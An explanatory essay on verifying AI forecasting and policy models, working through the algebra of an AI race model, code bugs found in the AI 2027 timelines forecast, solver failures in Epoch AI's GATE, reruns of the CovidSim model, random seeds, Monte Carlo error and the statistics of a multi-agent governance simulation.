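None of this rules out superexponential growth. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland argues that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this curve with its *AI Futures Model*, which put the median date for full coding automation roughly three to five years later, mostly because it better modelled how AI speeds up AI research.

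### The payoffs in the race model

Han and colleagues give equations for their AI race model, so a checker can derive the result and compare it with the paper's. The paper's main claim is about a "middle range" of risk, and the checker needs to derive where that range begins and ends.

Two developers race for a prize B, and in every round they also share a market benefit b in proportion to their speed. A safe developer bears a cost c per round and moves at speed 1, so it finishes in W rounds. An unsafe developer moves at speed s > 1 and finishes in W/s rounds. If it always skips safety, it loses everything to a disaster with probability p. The paper's full version also gives the unsafe developer a chance of being caught in each round, which is left out for now.

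These rules give the following average payoffs per round. The last column uses values from the paper: b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000.

| Developer | Rival | Average payoff per round | With the example values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | 152.4 × (1 − p) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) | 77 × (1 − p) |

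The safe developer in the second row gets none of the prize, because the faster rival always wins. In the bottom two rows, B is multiplied by s because an unsafe developer needs fewer rounds, so it earns a larger share of the prize in each round.

The lower end of the range is the risk p above which everyone gets a higher payoff if all act safely than if all act recklessly. This requires 51 > 77 × (1 − p), or p > 1 − 51/77 ≈ 0.338.

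The upper end is the risk above which developers actually settle on safety. Since developers imitate success, this depends on which strategy spreads more easily. Han and colleagues call one strategy "risk-dominant" over another if a single newcomer using it is more likely to take over a population of the other type than the reverse. In a large population this comes down to asking which strategy earns more when half the developers use each. A safe developer then meets each kind of rival equally often, so the condition is

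51 + 0.6 > (152.4 + 77) × (1 − p)

which gives p > 1 − 51.6/229.4 = 0.775.

Between 0.338 and 0.775, developers would all be better off if they were all safe, but imitation leads them all to be unsafe. According to the paper, regulation helps in this range, while below 0.338 risk-taking is better for all, and above 0.775 developers choose safety without a regulator.

The notation can also be wrong. The paper uses a capital Π for payoffs averaged over a whole race and a small π for payoffs in a single round, but it prints the general condition for risk dominance with the small letter. Anyone who took that literally would leave out both the prize and the disaster, compare 1 + 0.6 with 2.4 + 2, and conclude that unsafe development is risk-dominant at any level of risk. The supplement uses the right quantities, so the error is only in the notation, but it could take a careful reader an afternoon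 to work that out.

### When the short formulas hold

The paper's text gives two short formulas, 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), rather than 0.338 and 0.775. For s = 1.5, they equal 0.333 and 0.778. Both formulas ignore the per-round amounts b and c, which hardly matter if the prize is large enough. The first condition then becomes B/(2W) > (1 − p) × sB/(2W), and B and W cancel, leaving p > 1 − 1/s. In the second condition, the safe side is still B/(2W), and the 3 in the formula comes from the unsafe side, which is sB/W + sB/(2W) = 3sB/(2W).

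So the approximations hold when B/W, the prize per round, is much larger than b. In the example it is 100 against 4, and the errors are 0.004 and 0.003. They grow as the race gets longer:

| Rounds (W) | Prize per round | Safety better for all above | Always-safe selected above | Conditionally safe selected above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.338 | 0.775 | 0.769 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.368 | 0.755 | 0.698 |
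| 10,000 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.684 | 0.440 |
| Short formulas | — | 0.333 | 0.778 | 0.778 |

The last column is for a third strategy in the paper, conditional safety, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies the rival's previous move. The short formulas give this strategy the same threshold as always being safe, which is badly wrong at 10,000 rounds. In races that long, conditional safety wins out once the risk reaches 0.440, slightly below the level at which safety becomes better for everyone, so the problem that regulation was meant to solve no longer exists against this strategy. Han and colleagues treat long races separately and say that the dilemma can even reverse in them, with too much caution instead of too little.

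Formulas are sometimes published without the conditions under which they hold. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Han (2023) gives both thresholds in a chart caption as "the analytical conditions" for the zone that needs regulation. The caption doesn't mention B or W, although the text does distinguish short races from long ones. A reader who applied the caption alone to a race of 10,000 rounds would put the bottom of the zone at 0.333 instead of the correct 0.455.

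The chance of being caught also affects the numbers being compared. The values 0.338 and 0.775 are for a race without detection. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) used this version in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* because they found its simpler payoffs sufficient for short races. The original paper's main chart for short races assumes a 50% chance of detection per round. Repeating the derivation with that chance gives 0.333 and 0.768.

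That first number agrees exactly with the short formula, 1 − 1/s, by coincidence. For a large prize, the formula's error is about (2W/B) × (u − s × v)/s², where u is the market payoff per round when both developers are unsafe and v is the payoff when both are safe. With 50% detection, u is 1.5 and v is 1, so the error is zero when s = 1.5.

There is another approximation underneath. The rule about half the developers using each strategy is exact only for an infinitely large population, while the paper's simulations have 100 developers. A developer never plays against itself, and in a population of Z this changes the weights slightly. Payoffs against one's own kind count Z − 2 times and payoffs against the other kind Z times. For Z = 100 the condition becomes

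98 × 51 + 100 × 0.6 > (100 × 152.4 + 98 × 77) × (1 − p)

and the upper threshold is 0.778. The short formula also gives 0.778, so in this example two errors of about the same size cancel.

### Extreme values in the race model

As s approaches 1, the speed advantage disappears and the lower threshold falls to 0.02. It stays above zero because skipping safety still saves money. The upper threshold falls only to 0.66, which is higher than one would expect with so small a speed advantage. This is because, in the payoff table, an unsafe developer who is a tenth of a percent faster still takes the entire prize. If s were exactly 1, the safe and unsafe developers would finish together and share the prize, and the upper threshold would also drop to 0.02.

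This jump shows that much of the middle range comes from the assumption that the faster developer always wins everything, however small its lead. In a real race, luck would play some part, and a tiny advantage would presumably change the odds only a little. The jump is not an algebra mistake, and the paper does require s to be greater than 1.

The formula that the paper's supplement gives for the lower threshold in very long races also involves a division by zero. The threshold is 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − q²)), where q is the chance of being caught in a round, so the denominator is zero at q = 1. If b is more than 2c, the threshold falls without limit as q approaches 1, so safety is better for all at any level of risk. That makes sense, because an unsafe developer who is caught every time earns nothing from the market. This infinity therefore occurs where the model gives a sensible answer, unlike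 the one in the AI 2027 curve.

Setting q to zero reveals an error. The formula above becomes 1 − (b − 2c)/b, which is 0.5 for b = 4 and c = 1. A few lines later, the supplement gives the same threshold without detection as 1 − (b − 2c)(s + 1)/(2sb), which is 0.583. The second expression results from dividing by the payoff of an unsafe developer facing a safe rival instead of an unsafe one, so somebody probably used the wrong entry from the payoff table. The error doesn't affect the result, because the supplement uses only the highest of three thresholds, which is a different one, 0.636, in either case.

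The supplement also has a version for N teams, in which the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For two teams, N × H is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), matching the two-team formula. When there is detection, the exact payoffs for N teams do not quite reduce to the two-team ones, because they contain 1 − q instead of 1 − q². According to a footnote, this is because the N-team version simplifies the calculation by assuming that inspectors catch either all the unsafe teams or none.

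### Payoff per round or payoff per race

The choice of unit affects the policy conclusion much more than any of these slips. All the payoffs above are averages per round, and a race lasts 100 rounds if both developers are safe but 100/1.5, or 66.7, if at least one is unsafe. The payoff for a whole race is the average payoff multiplied by the number of rounds.

Two safe developers then earn 5,100 each over the race, and two unsafe ones earn 5,133 × (1 − p) each. Safety is better for all once the risk exceeds 0.65%, compared with 33.8% in the per-round version. The upper threshold moves less, from 0.775 to 0.664. With a large prize, the two thresholds approach 0 and 2/3, regardless of s.

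Both pairs split the same prize, but the unsafe pair looks 50% richer per round because it collects the prize in two thirds of the time. Over a whole race, finishing faster adds hardly any wealth, so the disaster risk is almost a pure loss.

Either payoff per round or payoff per race can be a valid measure. Payoff per round is right if developers who finish early can immediately enter another race with an equally large prize, or if society gains a lot from having the technology sooner. Payoff per race fits a prize that someone can win only once. The paper describes the prize as supremacy in a field of AI, which sounds more like a one-time prize, although there are many fields.

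*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses the same payoffs and short formulas to argue that punishing all risk-taking lowers welfare when the risk is below 1 − 1/s. It proposes letting developers choose whether to commit to safety, and sanctioning only those who break a commitment. If payoffs count per race, the low-risk zone in which punishment does harm almost disappears, which removes most of this objection to punishing all risk-taking. Other objections, such as the cost of enforcement, would remain.

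### What a correct derivation leaves untested

A correct derivation doesn't show that the inputs are realistic. A regulator can use the race model to decide what to do at a risk of 0.2 or 0.5, but has to know which risk applies. Han acknowledges that the data for estimating the risks and gains of skipping safety usually don't exist at an early stage, which is also when the advice would be most useful. The values b = 4 and c = 1 are illustrations, not measurements of any AI company. Observation, rather than algebra, is also needed to test whether developers copy whoever earns more, and the 2026 experiment with human participants is a start.

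The bigger doubt about the AI 2027 curve is its shape. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the superexponential formula, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.3855 years and α at 8.38%. Its horizon becomes infinite after 0.3855/0.0838 = 4.6 years. The other curve also grows faster than exponentially, but it never reaches infinity, and it gives a horizon of a few months in 2030. The two fit the existing data about equally well, and deriving both formulas correctly doesn't show which to believe. There were only 11 data points at the time, and titotal thinks, as METR did, that this is too few to justify anything more elaborate than a plain exponential.

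Checking the algebra alone also doesn't show whether the published charts came from the formula. To find that out, someone has to read the code. In the AI 2027 forecast, for example, the code for the research speed-up didn't calculate what the forecasters had intended.

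## Does the code do what the paper says?

Code tracing means following a headline claim back to the lines of code that produced it. Most of the work is reading, roughly in this order:

1. List every step the authors describe, from the raw data to the headline.
2. Find the line of code that performs each step, and note any step that has none.
3. Change an input to something absurd, run the program again with the same random seed, and see whether the result moves. If it doesn't, the input has no effect on the result, however prominent it is in the paper.
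4. Read the code in the other direction, looking for lines that no described step accounts for, especially numbers that someone typed in by hand.
5. Find out which run produced each published chart and table.

A spreadsheet is a program too, and the best-known case of an error in one is the debt study by Reinhart and Rogoff. It reported average growth of −0.1% for countries with public debt above 90% of GDP. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, could not reproduce the published averages from public data, so they obtained the working spreadsheet from Reinhart and Rogoff. The spreadsheet's formula for the average stopped five rows too early and left out five of the twenty countries.

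The spreadsheet mistake became famous, but it accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the gap. More of the gap came from missing years of data and from weighting each country equally. New Zealand's one high-debt year in the data, with growth of −7.6%, counted as much as Britain's nineteen years at 2.4%. Averaging the two countries equally gives −2.6%, while averaging all twenty years gives 1.9%. Herndon, Ash and Pollin's corrected figure for the whole group was 2.2%. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet mistake but defended their weighting and pointed out that growth was still lower at high debt.

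### The curve fit that the forecast didn't use

The code behind the AI 2027 timelines forecast is only about 300 lines long. In June 2025, titotal, who worked out the equation for the forecast's superexponential curve, compared the code with the write-up.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the more complicated of their two methods, called "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, and estimates when AI will reach a score of 1.5, their estimate of what the best human would achieve. From that date it extends the time horizon trend for a while, and then adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. Tracing the steps gives this:

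| Step in the write-up | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to past RE-Bench scores | Nothing. No function uses the scores |
| Find the date when AI reaches 1.5 | Draws a date from a range that each forecaster typed in |
| Extend the time horizon trend from that date | Does this, from a starting horizon and doubling time that the forecasters also estimated |
| Add the remaining gaps | Draws each gap's length from a range the forecasters chose |
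| Speed everything up as AI helps with research | Does this, but with a different formula from the one intended |

Doubling every RE-Bench score would not change the forecast. The typed-in ranges also differed a good deal from the fitted curve, which gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

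The fit depended on a guess about the maximum at which the logistic curve levels off, because data from before that point give little information about it. When titotal let a fitting program choose the maximum, the curve showed AI already close to it. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a maximum of 2.0. They tried values from 1.75 to 2.25 and wrote that the change made little difference, but all of those values are above the required score of 1.5. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach that score.

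titotal made a mistake here as well. The first version of the critique claimed that the write-up never listed the hand-set dates, and called this a falsehood. They were in fact in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal corrected the passage and apologised, but still thought that readers would come away believing the fitted curve fed the simulation.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, disputes that. Right below the dates, the write-up gave a reason for departing from the curve, and the two forecasters had different dates, which could not have happened if both had used the same fit. A careful reader could have worked out that the dates did not come directly from the curve. But half the method's name refers to the RE-Bench benchmark, and few readers would guess that its data played no direct part. The response also basically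 agrees that the RE-Bench step had no point, and attributes this mostly to time pressure.

### The graph that didn't come from the model

The AI 2027 website showed a steeply rising curve of time horizons next to the results of past AI models. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, called a version of it "AI 2027's prediction". When new AI models came out, he and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo plotted the models' results on the graph and said they fit the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell.

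No part of the published code draws this graph. titotal suspected this from the picture alone. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but on the curve the horizon took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds and only a year to go from 16 to 30, so the doubling time fell by about a third. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

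The 15% didn't match the model either, which used 10%. Without the research speed-up, the curve takes 37 months to reach a horizon of ten working years at 10%, and 28 months at 15%. The AI Futures Project describes the higher figure as a crude allowance for AI speeding up research, which the simulation handles separately.

The graph also had smaller problems. It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the newest AI model on it, at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15, and it left out the two oldest models. Much later, the project found a bug in the code that had drawn the curve. The code applied the 15% reduction each time the logarithm of the horizon doubled, when it should have applied it each time the horizon itself doubled. For example, a horizon of 16 seconds has a base-2 logarithm of 4. Doubling that logarithm to 8 gives a horizon of 256 seconds, or about four minutes, which is four doublings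 of the horizon. Doubling the logarithm again gives about 18 hours.

Lifland then plotted the curve against the simulated runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 story. A checker would want this kind of comparison for any published chart. The curve was at the edge of the runs, with faster growth in 2025 than nearly all of them. The AI Futures Project apologised and explained that Lifland had planned to use a real run but ran out of time.

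The project also argued that the error had weakened its case, because the drawn curve was too high in 2025 and new results that only matched it would have been above the model's central run. That is true, but it supports only the claim that horizons are growing quickly. The project acknowledges that those results gave little evidence about whether growth was superexponential.

### Running the forecast backwards

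The mistake with the largest effect on the date was in the part of the code that models how research speeds up. A multiplier sets how much faster AI developers improve their algorithms than they did in 2024. In the median run, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and, with Lifland's values, reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code has to fill in the values in between.

titotal tested this by running the simulation with negative time steps, which is called a backcast. The result was a speed in 2022 of about 0.6, which would make progress in 2025 roughly two thirds faster than three years earlier. Jurkovic's own estimate in the write-up was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster than it would have been without them. In fact, the starting value of 1.1 came from that estimate.

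To see what went wrong, let x be the share of the required progress that developers have made so far, so that x is 0 at the start, 1 when the superhuman coder arrives and negative in the past. The published code calculated

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which is the actual contribution of AI:

multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

| Share of required progress (x) | Published code | Intended formula |
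|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two formulas agree at both ends, so a test of the starting and final values would have found nothing. A multiplier of 0.40 makes no sense if the comparison is with research that uses no AI at all, because it would mean that AI tools had held researchers back. (The model averages the multiplier with 1, because AI tools don't speed up the growth of computing power. This turns the 0.40 into an overall speed of 0.70.)

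To estimate the effect on the forecast, suppose the superhuman coder needs 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, roughly the median in the model. Adding up the calendar time at each stage gives about 31 months with the published formula and 39 with the intended one. The AI Futures Project reports that fixing the bug in the full simulation moves the median by 9 months, close to the 8 from this rough calculation.

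titotal thought that the forecasters had chosen a bad equation, while the project describes a correct idea and a programming slip. The published write-up can't settle this, because it was too vague to show which formula they wanted. The best evidence for a slip is that the original code stored the multipliers with 1 already subtracted, which would be odd if nobody intended to interpolate them in that form. Code tracing needs a description precise enough for the code to contradict it.

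With the bug fixed, the backcast stays close to the project's average of six people's estimates of how much earlier AI models had sped up research. But all six worked on the forecast or with the project, and their estimates were based on judgement rather than measurement. The fix also brought the superexponential curve closer to past time horizons, which the project attributes largely to luck, but moved the ordinary exponential curve further from the earliest three.

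### Mistakes accepted, conclusion defended

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for good criticism, and it gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. It rejected most of titotal's objections, including the objection that it gave superexponential growth too much weight. The corrections it accepted from the two critics, along with a few small improvements of its own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

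Whether the conclusion survived depends on which one is meant. The project defends the claim that 2027 was a plausible year, and 30% is still a high probability for something with such large consequences. But anyone who had planned around the median would have been off by 27 months before any new evidence appeared.

The rest of the argument was about whether a model with such flaws is useful. titotal would want strong conceptual reasons or a good match with existing data before anyone bases a decision on a model, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid making assumptions about AI timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is implicitly betting on how soon AI will transform the job market, and an explicit model at least lets others find the mistakes. It adds that errors of this size are common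 in the field and can make forecasts too early or too late. Correcting some inputs in an earlier model by Tom Davidson would move its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

*The practical value of flawed models* describes a test run of the forecast's code, done before the critique because the curve looked suspicious, with the probability of superexponential growth set to almost zero. It praises titotal's technical critique but finds the philosophical conclusions too confident. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, accepts several of the criticisms and thinks that most other claims about the future of AI would fail this kind of inspection much faster. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. Zvi disagrees, because a competent stranger had just reviewed the model in public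 and the authors had responded.

That is a fair description of what happened to AI 2027. But titotal looked at the code only because the scenario had an enormous audience, and a model that ten officials read is unlikely to get the same attention. Rough models are also easiest to justify when readers can tell which parts are judgement. A forecaster's guess about a date may well be useful, but presenting it next to a curve fitted to data makes it look as if it came from the data too.

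The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicts later dates than its old model, which the project attributes more to better modelling than to new data. The old code represented AI's help with research as a multiplier that rose along a curve. The new model calculates how much automated coding would help, given that experiments also need computing power, and treats the skill of choosing good experiments separately. It also accounts for a possible slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff.

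Several changes respond to the code review. The new model drops the RE-Bench step and starts the simulation in 2012, so every run can be compared with the past before anyone uses its forecast. It keeps the superexponential curve, with each doubling taking about 8% less time than the one before. Lifland's personal median for the superhuman coder had been 2030 when the old model's preferred method gave December 2028, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He makes a smaller allowance for the new model because the project has tested it more thoroughly.

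### When the solver stops in the wrong place

GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, can give wrong results even when every formula in its code is right, because the search for the planner's best investment plan can fail. Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that this makes the results unreliable for some ranges of inputs.

A checker can first rule out ordinary coding errors by testing formulas one at a time, at points where the answer is easy to work out by hand. One formula in *GATE* gives the share of labour tasks that AI can do, f, from the effective computing power C that went into the AI, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Between the point where automation starts to rise and the point where it is complete, it amounts to

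f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C) / Δ)

Here f₀ is the share AI can do at the start, T is the computing power needed to automate everything, and Δ is the number of tenfold increases in computing power between the start and T. For example, if f₀ = 10% and Δ = 4, a hundredth of T is two tenfold steps short of T, so the function should return 55%. If a programmer forgot the logarithms and interpolated C directly, it would return 11%.

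The search is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance. The solver may stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a quite different plan would be better. Two runs with almost the same settings can then produce different plans.

For this reason, Epoch AI advises users who get an unintuitive result to change the settings slightly and see whether the output changes a lot. If moving a parameter from −0.65 to −0.66 lowered growth from 23% to 22.8%, that would be fine, but a fall to 9% would suggest at least one of the searches had failed.

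A jump doesn't prove there is an error, since some models really do have thresholds. The race model's upper threshold, for example, jumps as soon as one developer is even slightly faster than the other. A more direct test for a model like GATE is to take the plan from the neighbouring run and calculate how good it is for the planner under the original settings. If it beats the plan the solver found for those settings, the solver missed a better one.

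Small changes also can't reveal a fault that affects all the runs equally. The optimiser in the Chinchilla study stopped too early every time, and its answers looked stable. Starting the search from several very different plans is a better test for this kind of fault.

### Writing the model again

Re-implementing a model can catch errors that a reader of the original code would overlook. This takes much less work now that AI can write most of the program, but the new version can also contain errors.

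Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an experiment, published in February, in which a staff member asked Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to build a working copy of the interactive version of GATE. Claude Code was given the GATE paper, the original web page and the range for each parameter. The copy looked convincing, but many of its predictions differed vastly from those of the official simulation, including much lower growth in the main scenario.

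The Epoch AI writer assumes that the new version is wrong. That is likely, since the tool wrote it quickly and the solver is delicate, but the comparison alone doesn't show it. The paper also contradicts itself in places, for example by giving two defaults for returns to software research, and anyone who rebuilds GATE from it has to decide how to resolve these contradictions. To find the cause, a checker could give both programs the same fixed investment plan, so that neither has to search for one, and compare the results year by year. If the results match, the solver probably caused the difference. If not, the first quantity that differs shows where to look.

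People who build simulations have worked on this problem for a long time. Robert Axtell, Robert Axelrod, Joshua Epstein and Michael Cohen (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tested whether Sugarscape, Epstein and Axtell's simulation of an artificial society, could reproduce the results of Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. They distinguished three levels of agreement, which are easy to illustrate with the earlier example of AI developers who each have a 10% chance of an accident:

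| Level | What it requires | In the accident example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical identity | Exactly the same numbers | Two programs use the formula 1 − 0.9^10 and both print 65.13% |
| Distributional equivalence | Results that statistical tests can't tell apart | Two simulations of 10,000 years each give 64.9% and 65.4% |
| Relational equivalence | The same relationships between quantities | In both, risk rises with the number of developers, by less each time |

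Programs that draw different random numbers can't be expected to match exactly, so distributional equivalence is usually the closest match to expect from independently written simulations. Testing for it is informative only with enough runs. With only 50 simulated years each, two programs with true risks of 65% and 50% would often pass as equivalent.

The headline claim determines how closely the two programs' results must match. Relational equivalence may be enough for a claim that regulation helps only at intermediate levels of risk, as long as the second program also produces such a range. It would not be enough for a forecast that gives a 30% probability of an event by a certain year, because two programs can both show faster progress with more automation and still give dates a decade apart.

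The AI 2027 dispute included a small alignment exercise. The AI Futures Project redrew titotal's backcast of time horizons with its own code, which still had the bug. The superexponential curve fitted the past poorly in both versions, but the exponential curve fitted substantially better in the project's version than in titotal's. The two versions used inputs from different forecasters, Lifland and Jurkovic, but the project found that these inputs gave very similar curves. It concluded that the problem was probably in titotal's version, but did not identify the cause.

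## What does rerunning a simulation with the same seed prove?

A program run twice from the same seed should give the same answer to the last digit, while independently written simulations can agree only statistically. An exact match is possible because computers usually calculate their "random" numbers, starting from the seed and working out each number from the one before, using a rule whose output has no obvious pattern.

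A toy version of such a rule is to multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, this gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. Dividing each by 16 gives draws between 0 and 1: 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875 and 0.625. If a simulated AI developer has an accident whenever the year's draw is below 0.1, every run that starts from 7 has the accident in year two. Real generators use much larger numbers but work on the same principle.

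The seed fixes the list of random draws but not how the program uses them. If a programmer adds a line that uses one draw to shuffle the developers before the first year, every later step uses the next draw in the list, and the accident comes in year one. Changes to software libraries can also alter the results. The statistics language R changed its method of drawing samples in 2019, so the same seed can give different samples in versions from before and after the change.

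Programs that split their work between processors can also give different results from the same seed. If the processors share one generator, the draws each simulated future gets depend on which processor draws first. Even without random draws, the order of addition can change a sum, because computers round as they go. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different chips and libraries split long sums differently. The effect is usually tiny, but if it pushes one simulated agent across a threshold, everything after that can change.

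### Saved outputs, the same seed and new seeds

When authors write that they "reran" their results, they can mean quite different amounts of work.

| What the checker does | What a match shows | What a mismatch points to |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculates the tables from saved outputs | The tables come from these outputs | A copying error, or outputs from another version |
| Replays the program with the same seed | This program, with these settings, produces the outputs | Changed code, libraries or hardware, or a random step without a seed |
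| Runs the program with new seeds | The result doesn't depend on one lucky set of draws | An unusual original seed, or too few runs, if the gap is larger than Monte Carlo error |

None of these would catch a wrong formula, such as the one that made an accident certain with ten developers.

The first check is much faster than the second. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that records what AI agents do when they look things up and cite sources. Rechecking a saved record took about 1.3 milliseconds, while running the agent again took about 17 seconds. They call the faster check "bundle replay", but it doesn't run the agent, so it would count here as a check of saved outputs.

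The best-known rerun of a policy simulation was of the Covid model behind Imperial College London's Report 9. In March 2020, Report 9 suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government did nothing, and many people credit it with hastening the lockdown. According to the University of Cambridge, Imperial did not immediately release the code of the model, CovidSim. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, later reran all the simulations and certified that the report's key findings were reproducible. He used a reworked version of the program, so his check supports the findings more directly than it supports the exact code of March 2020. He did not review the epidemiology.

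Other researchers, in Edinburgh, used the released code to check whether the model had been good. According to Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, they found that it had produced good forecasts. They had to compare the model with what happened, because rerunning it could not show whether its forecasts were good.

A certificate doesn't always mean that the numbers matched, either. In *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012*, Eglen (2020) checked a different Imperial model, of the epidemic in American states. The check produced "qualitatively similar results" with different absolute values, and Eglen still judged the key findings reproducible. Such a match may be enough to support a claim about which policy works better, but not one about how many people will die.

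### How many decimals a simulation can support

A checker who uses new seeds needs to know how much difference to expect. Suppose the true probability of an event in the model is p. Each run counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and this count has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, so the standard error, the typical distance between the simulated and the true probability, is

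standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For a result of 10% from 1,000 runs, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 8.1% to 11.9%.

The same formula can be used to decide how many decimals a table may print. A reasonable minimum is a standard error no larger than one unit of the last digit, since otherwise that digit mostly reflects the choice of seed. If the unit is u, this requires at least p(1 − p)/u² runs. A stricter rule is that the 95% interval should extend no more than half a unit each way, the range that rounding already implies. That takes p(1 − p) × (3.92/u)² runs, about 15 times as many.

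| Printed result | Runs needed (minimum) | Runs needed (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 14,000 |
| 10.0% | 90,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10.00% | 9 million | 138 million |

So a modeller with 1,000 runs may print 10% but not 10.0%, and each further decimal takes a hundred times as many runs.

The published result and the checker's result both have Monte Carlo error. Suppose they are 10% and 12%, each from 1,000 runs. The standard error of the difference is √(0.0095² + 0.0103²), or 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of two points is unremarkable. With 10,000 runs each, the same gap would be 4.5 standard errors, and the checker should look for another cause.

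Running new seeds can also reveal that someone picked a seed because it gave a good result. If the true probability is 10% and a modeller tries twenty seeds with 1,000 runs each, the highest estimate will typically be about 11.8%. Rerunning the model with that seed will reproduce the 11.8%.

The formula fails for very rare events, which matters because the field is so concerned with catastrophes. If none of 1,000 runs ends in catastrophe, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model with a true risk of 0.3% would produce 1,000 runs without a catastrophe about 5% of the time, so one can reasonably conclude only that the model's risk is probably below 0.3%.

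N also has to count independent runs. Eighty simulated agents who influence each other for 100 steps are one run, not 8,000 observations.

### Five seeds and fifteen comparisons

*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates eighty simple agents on a network in which a few have many connections. Every ten steps, a language model proposes a message meant to make the agents cooperate more, and the program adds other candidate messages, many of them designed to break the rules. In the "unconstrained" condition, the program picks the message it predicts will produce the most cooperation, which is always one based on fear. In the "naive" condition, it first removes forbidden messages and then picks the most intense one left. In the "governed" condition, it also penalises manipulation and weakens the effect of the message it picks.

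De Curtò and de Zarzà multiply cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness into one ethical score. Their main result is that governance raises this score by 14.9%, from 0.645 to 0.741. Both figures come from one seed. The main table gives the second as 0.741 ± 0.047, but the 0.047 measures variation over the last 15 steps of that run, not how much the score would change with another seed.

They then ran each condition with five seeds. The averages are 0.650 and 0.737, an improvement of 13.4%, so the headline figure overstated the improvement only slightly. Eight of the 15 single-seed values lie outside the corresponding five-seed intervals, although the paper says they all lie inside. For instance, autonomy under governance was 0.985 in the single run, but the interval is 0.988 to 0.990. This isn't alarming, because the intervals are for averages, and single runs vary more than averages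 do. But it does mean that the comparison can't show that the first seed was typical, as they intended.

The paper compares conditions using the Mann–Whitney test, which considers only how the runs rank. When five governed and five unconstrained runs are sorted by score, the governed runs can occupy 252 different sets of five places. If governance made no difference, each set would be equally likely. The most extreme result is that the governed runs take the top five places. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.0079.

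De Curtò and de Zarzà got exactly this value, 0.0079, for four of their five measures. But they compared three pairs of conditions on each measure, making 15 comparisons, and corrected for this with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The smallest possible corrected p-value was therefore 15 × 0.0079 = 0.119, so no result could have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. They could have worked this out before the first run. With six seeds per condition, there are 924 possible arrangements and the smallest corrected p-value is 15 × 2/924 = 0.032, so three more runs, one per condition, would have made it possible to pass.

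They acknowledge that the corrected values miss the threshold and point to the size of the effects instead. That is a fair defence of the comparison between governed and unconstrained agents, since the two groups didn't overlap in any of the five seeds. They could also have named one main comparison in advance, which would have needed no correction.

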